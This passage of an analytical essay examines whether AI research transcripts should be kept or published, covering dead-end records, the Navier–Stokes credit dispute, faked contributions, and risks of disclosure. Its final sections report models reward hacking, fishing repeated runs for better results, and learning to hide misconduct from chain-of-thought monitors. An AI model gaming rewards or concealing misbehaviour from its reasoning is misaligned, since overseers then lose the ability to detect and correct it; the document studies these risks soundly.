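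On 450 questions about the research, the packages raised the agents' accuracy from 72.4% to 93.7%. The largest improvement, from 15.7% to 81.4%, was on 35 questions about failures. This was to be expected, because the ordinary materials didn't contain most of those answers. The packages for published papers also drew on experts' detailed lists of what someone would need to reproduce the work, which agents without the packages didn't have. The experiment therefore shows the value of the extra information more clearly than the value of the format.

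In a second experiment, agents tried to reproduce results from 15 of the papers. With the packages, the success rate, weighted toward harder tasks, rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. The packages did better on eight papers, tied on five and did worse on two. Liu and colleagues left the map of dead ends out of the materials, so the improvement must have come from the rest of the package. They attribute it largely to settings that the papers had omitted. This result supports saving a complete run record, but it is not evidence that records of failures help.

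Only their last experiment directly tested whether a record of dead ends helps. Agents had up to eight hours to improve on an existing solution to each of five programming tasks, and some had a record of what earlier agents had tried. On all five tasks, the agent with the record made a useful first move sooner. On one task, it settled on a good approach after nine minutes, while the other agent took 395 minutes to notice the same idea. On another, the agent without the record tried a known dead end after 19 minutes, gave up, and tried it again more than five hours later.

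On two of the tasks, the agent with the record lost its early lead and finished behind. In one, which involved making a calculation run faster on a graphics chip, it stuck to a design recommended in the record, while the other agent kept experimenting and found a way to compress the input that no earlier agent had recorded. When Liu and colleagues repeated these two tasks with an older, weaker model, the record helped on both. They suggest that a record is most useful when it contains ideas the agent couldn't easily find by itself. The study had few runs, so chance may explain some of the differences, and it didn't cover mathematics.

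A recorded dead end could mislead people too. If a 2026 model failed to prove a lemma, a mathematician in 2028 shouldn't conclude that the approach is hopeless. Liu and colleagues propose labelling each dead end with the kind of model that reached it, so that a more capable successor can give it less weight. A useful entry would also include what the model actually ran and how it failed.

Records of failure can also help a reader judge the final result. *XScientist* (2026) describes a system for long-running AI research that keeps discarded and repaired branches for this reason. An agent that sees only the successful experiment can't tell whether its predecessor changed the measure of success partway through or dropped a comparison that went badly.

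The agents in the five-task experiment learned about earlier failures from extracts of thousands of raw transcripts. Liu and colleagues had other agents read the transcripts first and extract the failed approaches and partial successes. They also removed any attempt that had beaten the existing solution, so that the agents couldn't simply copy it. Companies could similarly publish a digest of the dead ends behind their mathematical results and keep the original transcripts. If a later reader doubted an entry, or a better model could extract more from the failures, the company could go back to the full text.

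## Can transcripts settle who deserves credit?

A complete set of dated prompts can show when a group started work on a problem and what its members told the model, but not whose earlier work shaped the model in training. Both issues came up in September 2026, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours after Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, released results on closely related problems. The two mathematicians had been putting their unpublished drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the basic question of trust, whether researchers can safely use the leading labs' tools on unpublished discoveries.

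### What OpenAI's agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f and ∇ · u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The prize question is whether motion that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which many of the same researchers study.

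The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and proving any one of them would resolve it. Versions A and B state that smooth motion with no outside force stays smooth forever, in unlimited space or in a space that repeats like wallpaper. Versions C and D state that motion can break down in those two settings under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof of C and D. The fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, and its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite.

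Howlett wrote in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". The loophole is presumably the outside force, although Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that the official rules have always allowed one. On November 21, Shaw (2026) reported in *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof* that Buckmaster and Alpöge said they had closed the loophole with a new AI-aided write-up.

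Both groups relied on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Spain, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They combined infinitely many "layers", each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into a new solution that blows up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one, which the prize rules don't allow. The remaining step was to combine layers in a similar way while keeping the total force smooth.

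### Two accounts of the same week

Buckmaster and Alpöge worked on this for almost a year, mainly with Claude and Codex. By Buckmaster's account, progress was slow until August 15, when they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Lean verified the proof a week later. They planned to spend more time making it readable. Buckmaster later apologised that one of the papers they rushed out was "AI slop".

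OpenAI says it heard rumours on September 1 that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize problems. It had been training a new internal model since August 28, and decided to try the model on all the open ones. Its staff gave separate groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, along with some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the launch, and the Lean version took another 17 hours.

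The two sides spoke on September 6. Buckmaster says OpenAI's researchers first told him that the model had simply received the problem statement. Later in the conversation, he learned that a team had worked on the problem, starting with the unforced version, and that Codex had written even the prompt he had been shown. He asked whether the model had trained on his Codex sessions and got no answer.

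They also disagree about what OpenAI offered. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's reply that he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. Bubeck says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Buckmaster declined and said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as proposed. Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career, which Buckmaster took as a threat. Bubeck apologised for the wording but says he was reacting to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press.

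In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck promised him and Buckmaster "all the academic accolades." But when OpenAI wrote the message, it mistakenly believed that the pair had already solved Navier–Stokes.

### What the logs could answer

| Disputed point | Buckmaster | OpenAI | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did OpenAI start? | After news of the pair's work reached the company | September 1, after hearing rumours | Times in the prompt log |
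| What did people tell the model? | Much more than he was first told | Versions of the problem, then guidance based on the agents' own results | Complete prompt log |
| Did the agents look up the pair's drafts? | Doesn't know | No | Action log, including every file read |
| Did the drafts influence training? | Doesn't know | At first "unlikely", later "impossible" for some of them | Training records; the run record can't answer this |
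| What did OpenAI offer the pair? | Credit that excluded Alpöge | Priority for both, and a rewrite led by Buckmaster | Messages and witnesses to the calls |

The two sides roughly agree about the starting date. OpenAI admits that a rumour prompted its effort and that it later realised the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. The log would still help check the exact date, because news reports differ. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company deployed the agents on August 28, but OpenAI says that is when it began training the model. If Semafor were right, the work would have started before the rumours that supposedly prompted it.

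The prompts matter more. Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. He doubted that a model would choose it within days from the problem statement alone. But versions C and D of the problem mention a force, and OpenAI says it gave them to separate groups of agents. A complete prompt log would show when it did so, and whether anyone suggested a cascade of layers.

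Similar methods are fairly weak evidence of copying here. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method like the pair's, although Bubeck said its Euler proof was totally different. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their ideas, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts. The prompts would be far easier to check than the whole run record, since the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent one another 2.7 million messages. Reading one message every second, without sleeping, would take about a month.

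### Training leaves no entry in the log

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. In a stronger statement to the New York Times a day later, it called it "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*).

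That period includes the August breakthrough, so the denial probably covers the most valuable drafts, but it doesn't cover the project's earlier months or mention Alpöge's prompts. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and that he is not accusing anyone.

The agents' transcripts couldn't settle the matter. Suppose an agent wrote that it would try to choose the layers so that the total force stayed smooth. It could have taken this idea from a published paper or a draft in its training data, or worked it out itself, and the sentence might be identical in all three cases. If the agent used odd notation that appeared only in the drafts, or repeated a mistake from them, that would be strong evidence of influence. Finding no such traces would be much weaker evidence against influence, because a model can learn an idea without learning its wording.

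OpenAI's data records would be better evidence. Popular AI explains that OpenAI may train on personal Codex content unless the user opts out, but excludes content from business products by default. The Next Web therefore asks which products and plans the pair used and whether their data was eligible for training. If it was, OpenAI could search its training data for passages from the drafts. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through the run, so investigators would need to know what each version was trained on.

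The most direct test would be to train the model again without the drafts and see whether it still found the proof. That would be very expensive, and one failure to find it could be bad luck. Willison's complaint is more basic. He still doesn't know what AI companies mean when they say they use customers' data "to improve model performance".

### Priority is easier to establish than provenance

Scientists mostly give credit to whoever publishes first, whatever the history of the idea. 4gravitons' *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025) illustrates this with the physicists Wolfgang Pauli and Chen Ning Yang. Pauli seems to have had the idea for a theory first and to have done most of the key calculations, but he didn't publish because he thought the theory couldn't describe the real world. Yang published and got the credit, although there is evidence that he had read a letter by Pauli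 on the subject.

This standard leaves little to argue about. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and claims Navier–Stokes for itself. People are bothered that one group's private work may have helped the other, a possibility the usual rule doesn't cover.

The rumour was also a contribution in a way, although nobody would normally cite it. It gave OpenAI a reason to spend several million dollars of computing on these problems that week. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. He wonders whether news of an unpublished proof will have the same effect in mathematics. OpenAI was partly encouraged by a false report, since Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't solved the problem they were rumoured to have solved.

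The earlier work that contributed most was the easiest to credit, and nobody needed a transcript to do so because the mathematicians behind it had published their papers. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) names them and Fan Zheng, and notes that OpenAI's paper cites their work.

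### How much did the model do?

Bubeck's first message also said the proof came "with very little human input". Yet OpenAI's staff chose the problems, decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and passed ideas between groups of agents. Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they couldn't have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. Both descriptions may be accurate if people managed the search but didn't supply its ideas.

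Readers could test this by checking whether the logged prompts only managed the agents, such as by telling one group to read another's notes, or also supplied mathematics, such as by naming the right kind of vortex. But Codex helped write some of these prompts from the agents' earlier results, so a mathematical hint in a prompt may not have come from a person. To find its source, a reader would have to trace it back through the agents' messages and perhaps their reasoning, which is one of the better uses for full transcripts in a credit dispute.

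People may still disagree about credit once they know the facts. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers and found that respondents gave an AI less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. The survey was about writing, and mathematicians might judge a proof differently. Since journals don't accept AI systems as authors, such disagreements mostly affect how a paper describes the work. They could matter more in patent law, where a person must have conceived the invention.

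### New ideas and forgotten papers

An AI company can also take credit for work someone else published years ago. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers, which was useful, but hadn't solved the problems itself. Weil deleted the post.

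An action log would have been enough to prevent this mistake, because it would have shown the model searching for papers and finding them. An old solution is harder to recognise when the model never looks anything up. Google DeepMind had this problem when it tried an agent called Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open on Bloom's site. Its *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) reports useful answers to 13 of them. Five seemed to be new, and the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature. For three of those eight, Aletheia had produced its own solution before people found the published one. The researchers warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data as if it were new.

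Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that outsiders currently cannot tell reasoning from this kind of retrieval. Mossel adds that models rarely claim a discovery outright. Instead, a user asks whether a result is known, the model replies that it couldn't find the result anywhere, and the user announces it as new.

Mossel proposes that anyone who attributes a discovery to an AI system should release four things: the code that trained the model, a searchable copy of the training data, the model's architecture and weights, and the full log of prompts and responses. The log is the easiest of the four to provide, and Mossel thinks the data is perhaps the most important. None of the major commercial models comes with its training data, though IBM has released the code, data and weights for its Granite models.

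The four together would be a great improvement, because a reader who found a suspiciously good idea in a transcript could search the training data for its source. Mossel admits that she could still miss it if the source used different terms or another language. However, Mossel goes too far in requiring all four items before a discovery can be treated as scientifically valid. A Lean proof is valid whether or not the model borrowed the argument. The requirement makes more sense for claims about the model, such as the claim that it reasoned its way to a new idea. An easier test, which Mossel also suggests, is to compare how well a model answers questions about older results and newly derived ones.

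### A ledger of contributions

Many journals already ask who did what, using a list of 14 roles called CRediT, but those roles describe people. In *CreditMap*, Bansal and Gangwani add nine roles for AI. Their software intercepts a researcher's exchanges with a model and adds each contribution to a ledger. Each entry contains a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it, so if anyone altered an old entry, the next entry's fingerprint would no longer match.

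Bansal and Gangwani recorded 45 sessions and tested how many of 250 questions about where contributions came from could be answered correctly from different kinds of record.

| Record | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A statement that AI was or wasn't used | 0% |
| CRediT roles | 18% |
| CreditMap roles only | 68% |
| CreditMap roles and a timeline | 72% |
| Full CreditMap ledger | 94% |

The zero is a fair criticism of the usual journal disclosure, which can't be used to answer any question about who contributed what. The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because the ledger was designed to hold this kind of information. Most of the gain came from labelling the roles, and adding a timeline helped surprisingly little.

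Bansal and Gangwani also report that the ledger made attribution seem much fairer to reviewers simulated by four language models. They treat some of the smaller effects as exploratory until someone repeats the experiment with people. Readers would be wise to treat all the effects that way, since models' judgments about fairness are a poor guide to whether a rival mathematician would accept how the ledger assigns credit.

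### Grades and interaction cards

Google DeepMind's *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) proposes something shorter than a full transcript. It grades each result by how much of the work the AI did (H for mainly human, C for collaboration, A for essentially autonomous) and by its significance, from 0 for negligible novelty to 4 for a landmark breakthrough. A "human–AI interaction card" lists the most important exchanges. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* has a similar scale for the AI's role, with four levels (tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer), and matches each to a form of credit.

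Ana Ruiz's counterexample would be a C, and her card would include the message in which she suggested joining two networks. The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to grade. OpenAI could argue for an A because its staff supplied no mathematics, and a critic could argue for a C because the staff steered the search for four days. A card would at least let readers see which exchanges the grade was based on, but the person who chooses those exchanges will often be the one who wants the credit.

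### First Proof

Another approach is to measure what a model can do when nobody helps it. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians, including Martin Hairer, released ten questions from their unpublished research in a project called First Proof. They had already proved the answers, which they kept encrypted for about a week while others tried the questions. In preliminary tests, they gave leading public models one attempt at each question, and the models solved two.

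Allowing only one attempt prevents people from steering the model or choosing its best answer. When OpenAI tried the questions with an internal model, its staff sometimes picked the best of several attempts, and they asked the model to expand some proofs after experts had commented on them. OpenAI eventually judged about five of its ten answers likely to be correct. That is a good result, but it reflects the work of both the model and the people who helped it.

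Even First Proof couldn't entirely rule out retrieval. The public models solved two of its questions, but a nearly identical proof for one of them turned out to exist already. A sketch of the answer to another of its questions had been on Hairer's website. If 11 experts can overlook existing work in their own fields, a company that checks hundreds of results will overlook some too.

A controlled test of this kind can't show who deserves credit for a real discovery, because it has to use questions with known answers. But it can make a claim of autonomy more or less believable. If a model often solves unfamiliar research problems in one attempt, it is easier to believe that it solved a famous one with little help.

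### How to fake a contribution

Once credit depends on transcripts, people will have reasons to shape them, most simply by leaving something out. CreditMap's chain of fingerprints would reveal a changed entry, but not a conversation in another program. Mossel notes that a single chat log may also be incomplete because many services carry summaries from one chat to the next. Ruiz could explain her idea on Monday, open a new chat on Tuesday, and have the model suggest the same idea, seemingly spontaneously.

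AI companies would benefit from making their models look as if they work without human help. A company could have a mathematician work out the main idea at a blackboard, then run the model repeatedly, with a prompt that doesn't hint at the idea, until the model found it too. The company could then publish the genuine transcript of that run. It could also put the idea into the model's training data, which a prompt log would not show.

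Academics have the opposite incentive. Suppose the agent, not Ruiz, had first thought of joining the two networks. Ruiz could copy the suggestion into a new session as if it were her own and save only that session. The prompt log would then support her claim to the most important idea in the paper.

Requiring people to register each run before it starts would make it harder to report only the best one, since they would have to account for every registered run. Registration wouldn't reveal what they had said at a blackboard, so a journal could also ask each person to sign a statement listing any ideas that reached the model from outside the logs. People can lie in a signed statement too, but a false statement is harder to pass off as an oversight than a missing chat is.

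## What harm could publishing transcripts do?

A transcript usually contains much more than the result it led to. It may describe abandoned methods that have dangerous uses, repeat a user's private information, or give a rival thousands of worked steps to train on. A developer can avoid these harms by not publishing that transcript. But developers who expect the public to read their models' reasoning also have a motive to train the models to write reasoning that looks good. This harm is harder to contain because the training could affect every transcript, including unpublished ones.

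### Dangerous knowledge

A paper on a flaw in a security system might only prove that the flaw exists. The transcript behind it would also show which attacks failed, how the model got one to work, and its ideas for what to try next. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a record of earlier attempts saved an agent hours, and such a record could save an attacker time too.

A transcript can contain dangerous information even when the result is harmless. An agent looking for a medicine may reject some molecules because they are highly poisonous, and write down why. The paper would probably describe only the molecule that worked.

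Cryptography shows how quickly a developer's approach to disclosure can change. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a method of signing digital messages designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use.

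Anthropic was much more guarded by December 5, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. It said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, but they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries.

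They didn't explain why the timelines were sensitive. One likely reason is that an adversary who knew how long the search took could estimate what it would cost to repeat. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. In this case, an adversary could use even routine details in a run record, such as times and settings, to work out whether an attack was affordable.

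The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the National Security Agency's request. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied. The agency is also considering security clearances for AI industry workers who do sensitive cryptographic work, and a first look at any significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. If they were, a lab might need the agency's permission before it gave a transcript to a journal or repository.

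Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure but not slowing research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open inquiry and attempts to break it. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few AI labs. She has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

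Her distinction suggests that a lab could continue its research and still withhold the transcripts. Withholding them prevents outside cryptographers from checking the findings or looking for related weaknesses, but defenders can act without knowing the methods. Anthropic and OpenAI urged organisations to move to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses, and expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The case for withholding these transcripts is therefore strong, at least until most important systems have moved.

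Even keeping transcripts carries some risk. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worry China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A transcript that explains an attack step by step would be an obvious target. A lab has good reasons to keep that transcript, such as helping defenders understand the flaw, but should protect it far more carefully than the record of an ordinary proof.

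Most mathematical results are not like this. Nobody could do much damage with Ana Ruiz's 34-point network or the 20,000 words of attempted proof that preceded it. But the exceptions are hard to find. A transcript of 20 million tokens contains roughly 15 million words, which would take about 1,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Labs would have to use AI systems for most of the screening, and those systems could miss a passage that is dangerous only in the hands of someone who knows how to use it.

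### Private information

Publishing a reasoning transcript could expose secrets that the model's visible reply leaves out. *The 'Stolen Thoughts' Paper*, a summary of research on leaked reasoning by the software company MindStudio, reports that raw transcripts have contained passwords, dates of birth and credit card numbers.

Researchers may be more worried about their ideas. Suppose a colleague told Ruiz about an unpublished lemma in confidence, and she mentioned it to the agent while explaining the problem. The agent might discuss the lemma for several pages, decide it didn't help, and never refer to it again. Publishing the full transcript with Ruiz's paper would reveal the lemma before her colleague published it, and he could have trouble claiming it later.

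An agent can also find private material that its user never meant to discuss. If Ruiz let it search a folder of her papers, it might open a confidential referee's report and summarise it in its reasoning. She probably wouldn't notice, since she sees only a short summary of that reasoning. Before publishing the transcript, a developer would have to show it to her, and she would need to read it closely to spot the passage.

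Redaction, the removal of private material, works better for some secrets than for others. Software can search for anything with a standard format, such as a card number, and the owner of a leaked password can change it. Software is much less likely to recognise a colleague's unpublished lemma, and the colleague can't undo its publication. Researchers also can't use a redacted transcript to replay a run or recover the model's activations, because both require the exact text, so the developer would have to keep the original as well as the public copy.

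These are serious objections to publishing transcripts of researchers' private sessions, or of an agent's work on patient records. They apply much less to OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt about a problem that was already public. The typical transcript behind those results probably contains very little about any user.

### Commercial loss

Distillation works because a model can learn a method from worked examples. Anthropic's guide for programmers describes Claude finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. A rival with only the answer, 21, could teach its own model very little. If it also had the three divisions in Claude's reasoning, it could train its model to write each step. With enough examples, that model could learn to solve similar problems itself.

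Developers have evidence that rivals want such material. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation can be legitimate and that developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

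Anthropic also gives a safety reason for encrypting Claude's reasoning, which is that a copied model can gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards against misuse, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. The concern is reasonable because safeguards depend partly on training that a rival may not repeat. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making this argument, since the same encryption protects its business.

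When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the raw reasoning text. It later accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to create R1. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* adds that unmoderated reasoning could contain unsafe material.

Anthropic once chose to show Claude's raw reasoning, explaining that people who could observe how Claude thinks would find its answers easier to understand and check. It has since changed its position, though readers would still benefit in this way. Presumably it decided that the risk of copying now outweighs the benefit, which is a business judgement as well as a safety one.

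Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive matters. One test is whether a company would accept an arrangement that allows scrutiny but prevents copying. A company worried only about distillation should have little objection to a mathematician reading one transcript on the company's own computers. If it refused, it would probably have other reasons, such as hiding how it prompts its models or avoiding embarrassment.

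The commercial risk also depends on how much a company publishes. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that full transcripts for the ten results OpenAI documented in October would contain 10 million to 200 million tokens. Transcripts for all 372 results could contain up to 7.4 billion tokens and would cover unusually hard problems, often with computer-checked answers. The larger collection would be far more useful to a rival, so OpenAI has a better commercial case for withholding transcripts for all 372 results than for one or two.

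Openness can also attract customers. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, DeepSeek's decision to show R1's full reasoning was very popular and put pressure on Western developers to do the same. But DeepSeek had less to lose by showing the reasoning, because it had also released R1's weights, which anyone could use directly.

### What later models could learn

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so later models would probably train on a public archive of transcripts. They might learn useful methods from it, but also mistakes, odd habits, or ways of reasoning that hide what the model is doing.

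If a developer starts training a new model on reasoning from an older one that had learned to obscure its thinking, the new model could partly inherit the habit. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, raises this possibility in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It raises a similar worry about OpenAI, which sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. A reader of that review suggested that training on old reasoning could also teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, but was unsure how much this mattered in practice.

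These risks are plausible, but no scientific archive has been shown to cause them. They also involve a developer deliberately using selected examples to teach a model to reason, which should influence it much more than a few files among everything else on the web. Even if OpenAI published 7.4 billion tokens of transcripts, they would make up less than 0.1% of a training collection of 10 trillion tokens.

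A small amount of text can still influence a model if there is little else on the subject. Ruiz's transcript might be the longest document about her family of networks, and half of it argues for a false conjecture. A later model could learn that argument without the correction that follows. An archive could reduce this risk by clearly labelling its transcripts so that developers can leave them out of training, though developers would have to cooperate.

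Publishing transcripts would also make some later tests of AI models less informative. If a 2028 model produced Ruiz's counterexample, nobody could be sure whether it had worked out the answer or remembered it. Her paper would create the same doubt by printing the network. But the transcript would reveal how the network was found, including the idea of joining two smaller networks, so researchers couldn't use the problem to test whether a model thinks of that idea unaided.

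### Pressure to look good

In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another AI model, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. If the grader scores only the final answer, training does not directly reward the model for reasoning that is polite, reassuring or even sensible to a reader, as long as the reasoning helps it reach a good answer.

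Korbak and colleagues note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models that exploit a flaw in a task often write openly about it in their reasoning, with remarks such as "Let's hack". One reason for this candour is that developers penalise models for stating such intentions in their answers, but usually not in their reasoning.

Publicity could lead developers to train models not to mention misconduct in their reasoning. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating training runs to fish for better results, which would make an embarrassing headline. Its developer might respond by penalizing such remarks when training the next model. In an invented scoring scheme, an honest attempt earns 5 points, and fishing adds 2 because it makes the result look better. If the new grader deducts 3 points when the reasoning mentions fishing, a model that fishes scores 4 if it mentions this and 7 if it doesn't.

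A model that fishes and writes about it now gets 4 points, while the honest model gets 5. But a model that fishes without mentioning it gets 7, so training would favour hiding the fishing over stopping it. The results would be just as misleading, and auditors could no longer learn of the fishing from the transcripts.

In a similar case, OpenAI researchers showed that a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while continuing to misbehave (Baker et al., 2025). Korbak and colleagues cite this work when they warn that training the reasoning directly might make it reflect a model's decisions less faithfully.

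The experiment shows what can happen if a developer grades the reasoning, but it doesn't show that publication would lead developers to grade it. Whether it would depends on how companies react to embarrassment. Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that developers show reasoning to users, who could then report problems, but warned that this might create significant pressure to make the reasoning "look safe" and to avoid legal and reputational trouble. They made no recommendation either way.

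In its *Issue Brief* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declined to recommend publishing models' internal reasoning, so that developers would not face "external pressure to 'sanitize' or 'curate' thoughts". It wants developers to publish measurements of how well their models' reasoning can reveal misbehaviour. AI companies have an obvious commercial interest in the Forum's conclusion, but many of Korbak's co-authors work outside those companies and raised the same concern.

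DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, even though this slightly reduced performance. This is some evidence that developers adjust reasoning with readers in mind. The change is fairly innocent, and DeepSeek might have made it even if it had kept the reasoning private. But a developer willing to give up some performance for readability might also give some up to avoid a scandal.

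Summaries reduce the pressure, which is a point in favour of OpenAI's practice. If readers see only a summary, the company can edit it, or train a separate model to write tactful ones, and leave the original model's reasoning as blunt as before. But readers may then never see the most informative remarks, and they have to trust the company to preserve them somewhere.

### Would it be enough to keep transcripts and never grade them?

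A developer that saves every transcript and promises not to use the reasoning in training could still break that promise. OpenAI had a policy against directly grading its reasoning models' transcripts, but it later discovered that it had accidentally let graders see the reasoning as well as the answer in parts of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability but doesn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research, the reasoning of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was exposed in 8% of their reinforcement learning episodes.

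Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's evidence and mostly agreed with its conclusions. OpenAI had found that seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer thought these findings removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern involves rare but important remarks. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Redwood Research imagines that the model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of those attempts, and that the grader marked it down each time. That would be 15 attempts per million, too few to affect an average score. But in a very large training run, those attempts might be enough to teach the model not to mention such goals.

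Redwood Research thinks this is unlikely, but outsiders can't easily rule it out. They would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which OpenAI considers commercially sensitive. Similarly, a historian reading an archived transcript can't tell from the text whether the developer trained the model to leave certain things out. A useful run record would therefore state whether any grader saw the reasoning during training.

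Training can also change the reasoning indirectly, in ways that Korbak and colleagues and Redwood Research describe.

| How training reaches the reasoning | Would a rule against grading it help? |
|---|---|
| A grader scores the reasoning itself | Yes, if everyone follows the rule |
| A grader meant to score answers receives the reasoning by mistake | Only if someone notices |
| People see the reasoning while they rate answers, and it sways them | Yes, if the rule also covers what raters see |
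| Rewards for good-looking answers spill over into the reasoning, because the same network writes both | No |
| Developers read transcripts, close the loopholes they find, and train again | No |
| A new model trains on an older model's reasoning | No |

Closing loopholes can unintentionally make transcripts less useful for detecting cheating. Developers who look for loopholes by reading transcripts will find the ones that models write about and miss the ones that models use without mentioning them. After several rounds of repairs, a larger share of the remaining cheating will not appear in transcripts. Redwood Research thinks that spillover, or training on older models' reasoning, may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

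An experiment by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that even a routine training setting may make a model's reasoning misleading. They told models about flaws in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit the flaws, but the models learned to do so anyway. One model was trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and its reasoning was misleading when it cheated. Another model, trained without the penalty, also cheated, but its reasoning was faithful. The penalty may have discouraged the first model from writing unusual things, such as an admission of cheating. The experiment compared only two runs, and the researchers describe it as a small follow-up.

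A promise not to grade transcripts is therefore worth having but doesn't guarantee that they are candid. Most of the indirect effects would occur whether or not anyone archived the reasoning, so they are not a reason to delete it. Publication adds a large audience that can embarrass the company, which could pressure it to change how it trains its next model. A private archive creates much less of that pressure, especially if its readers have no say in training.

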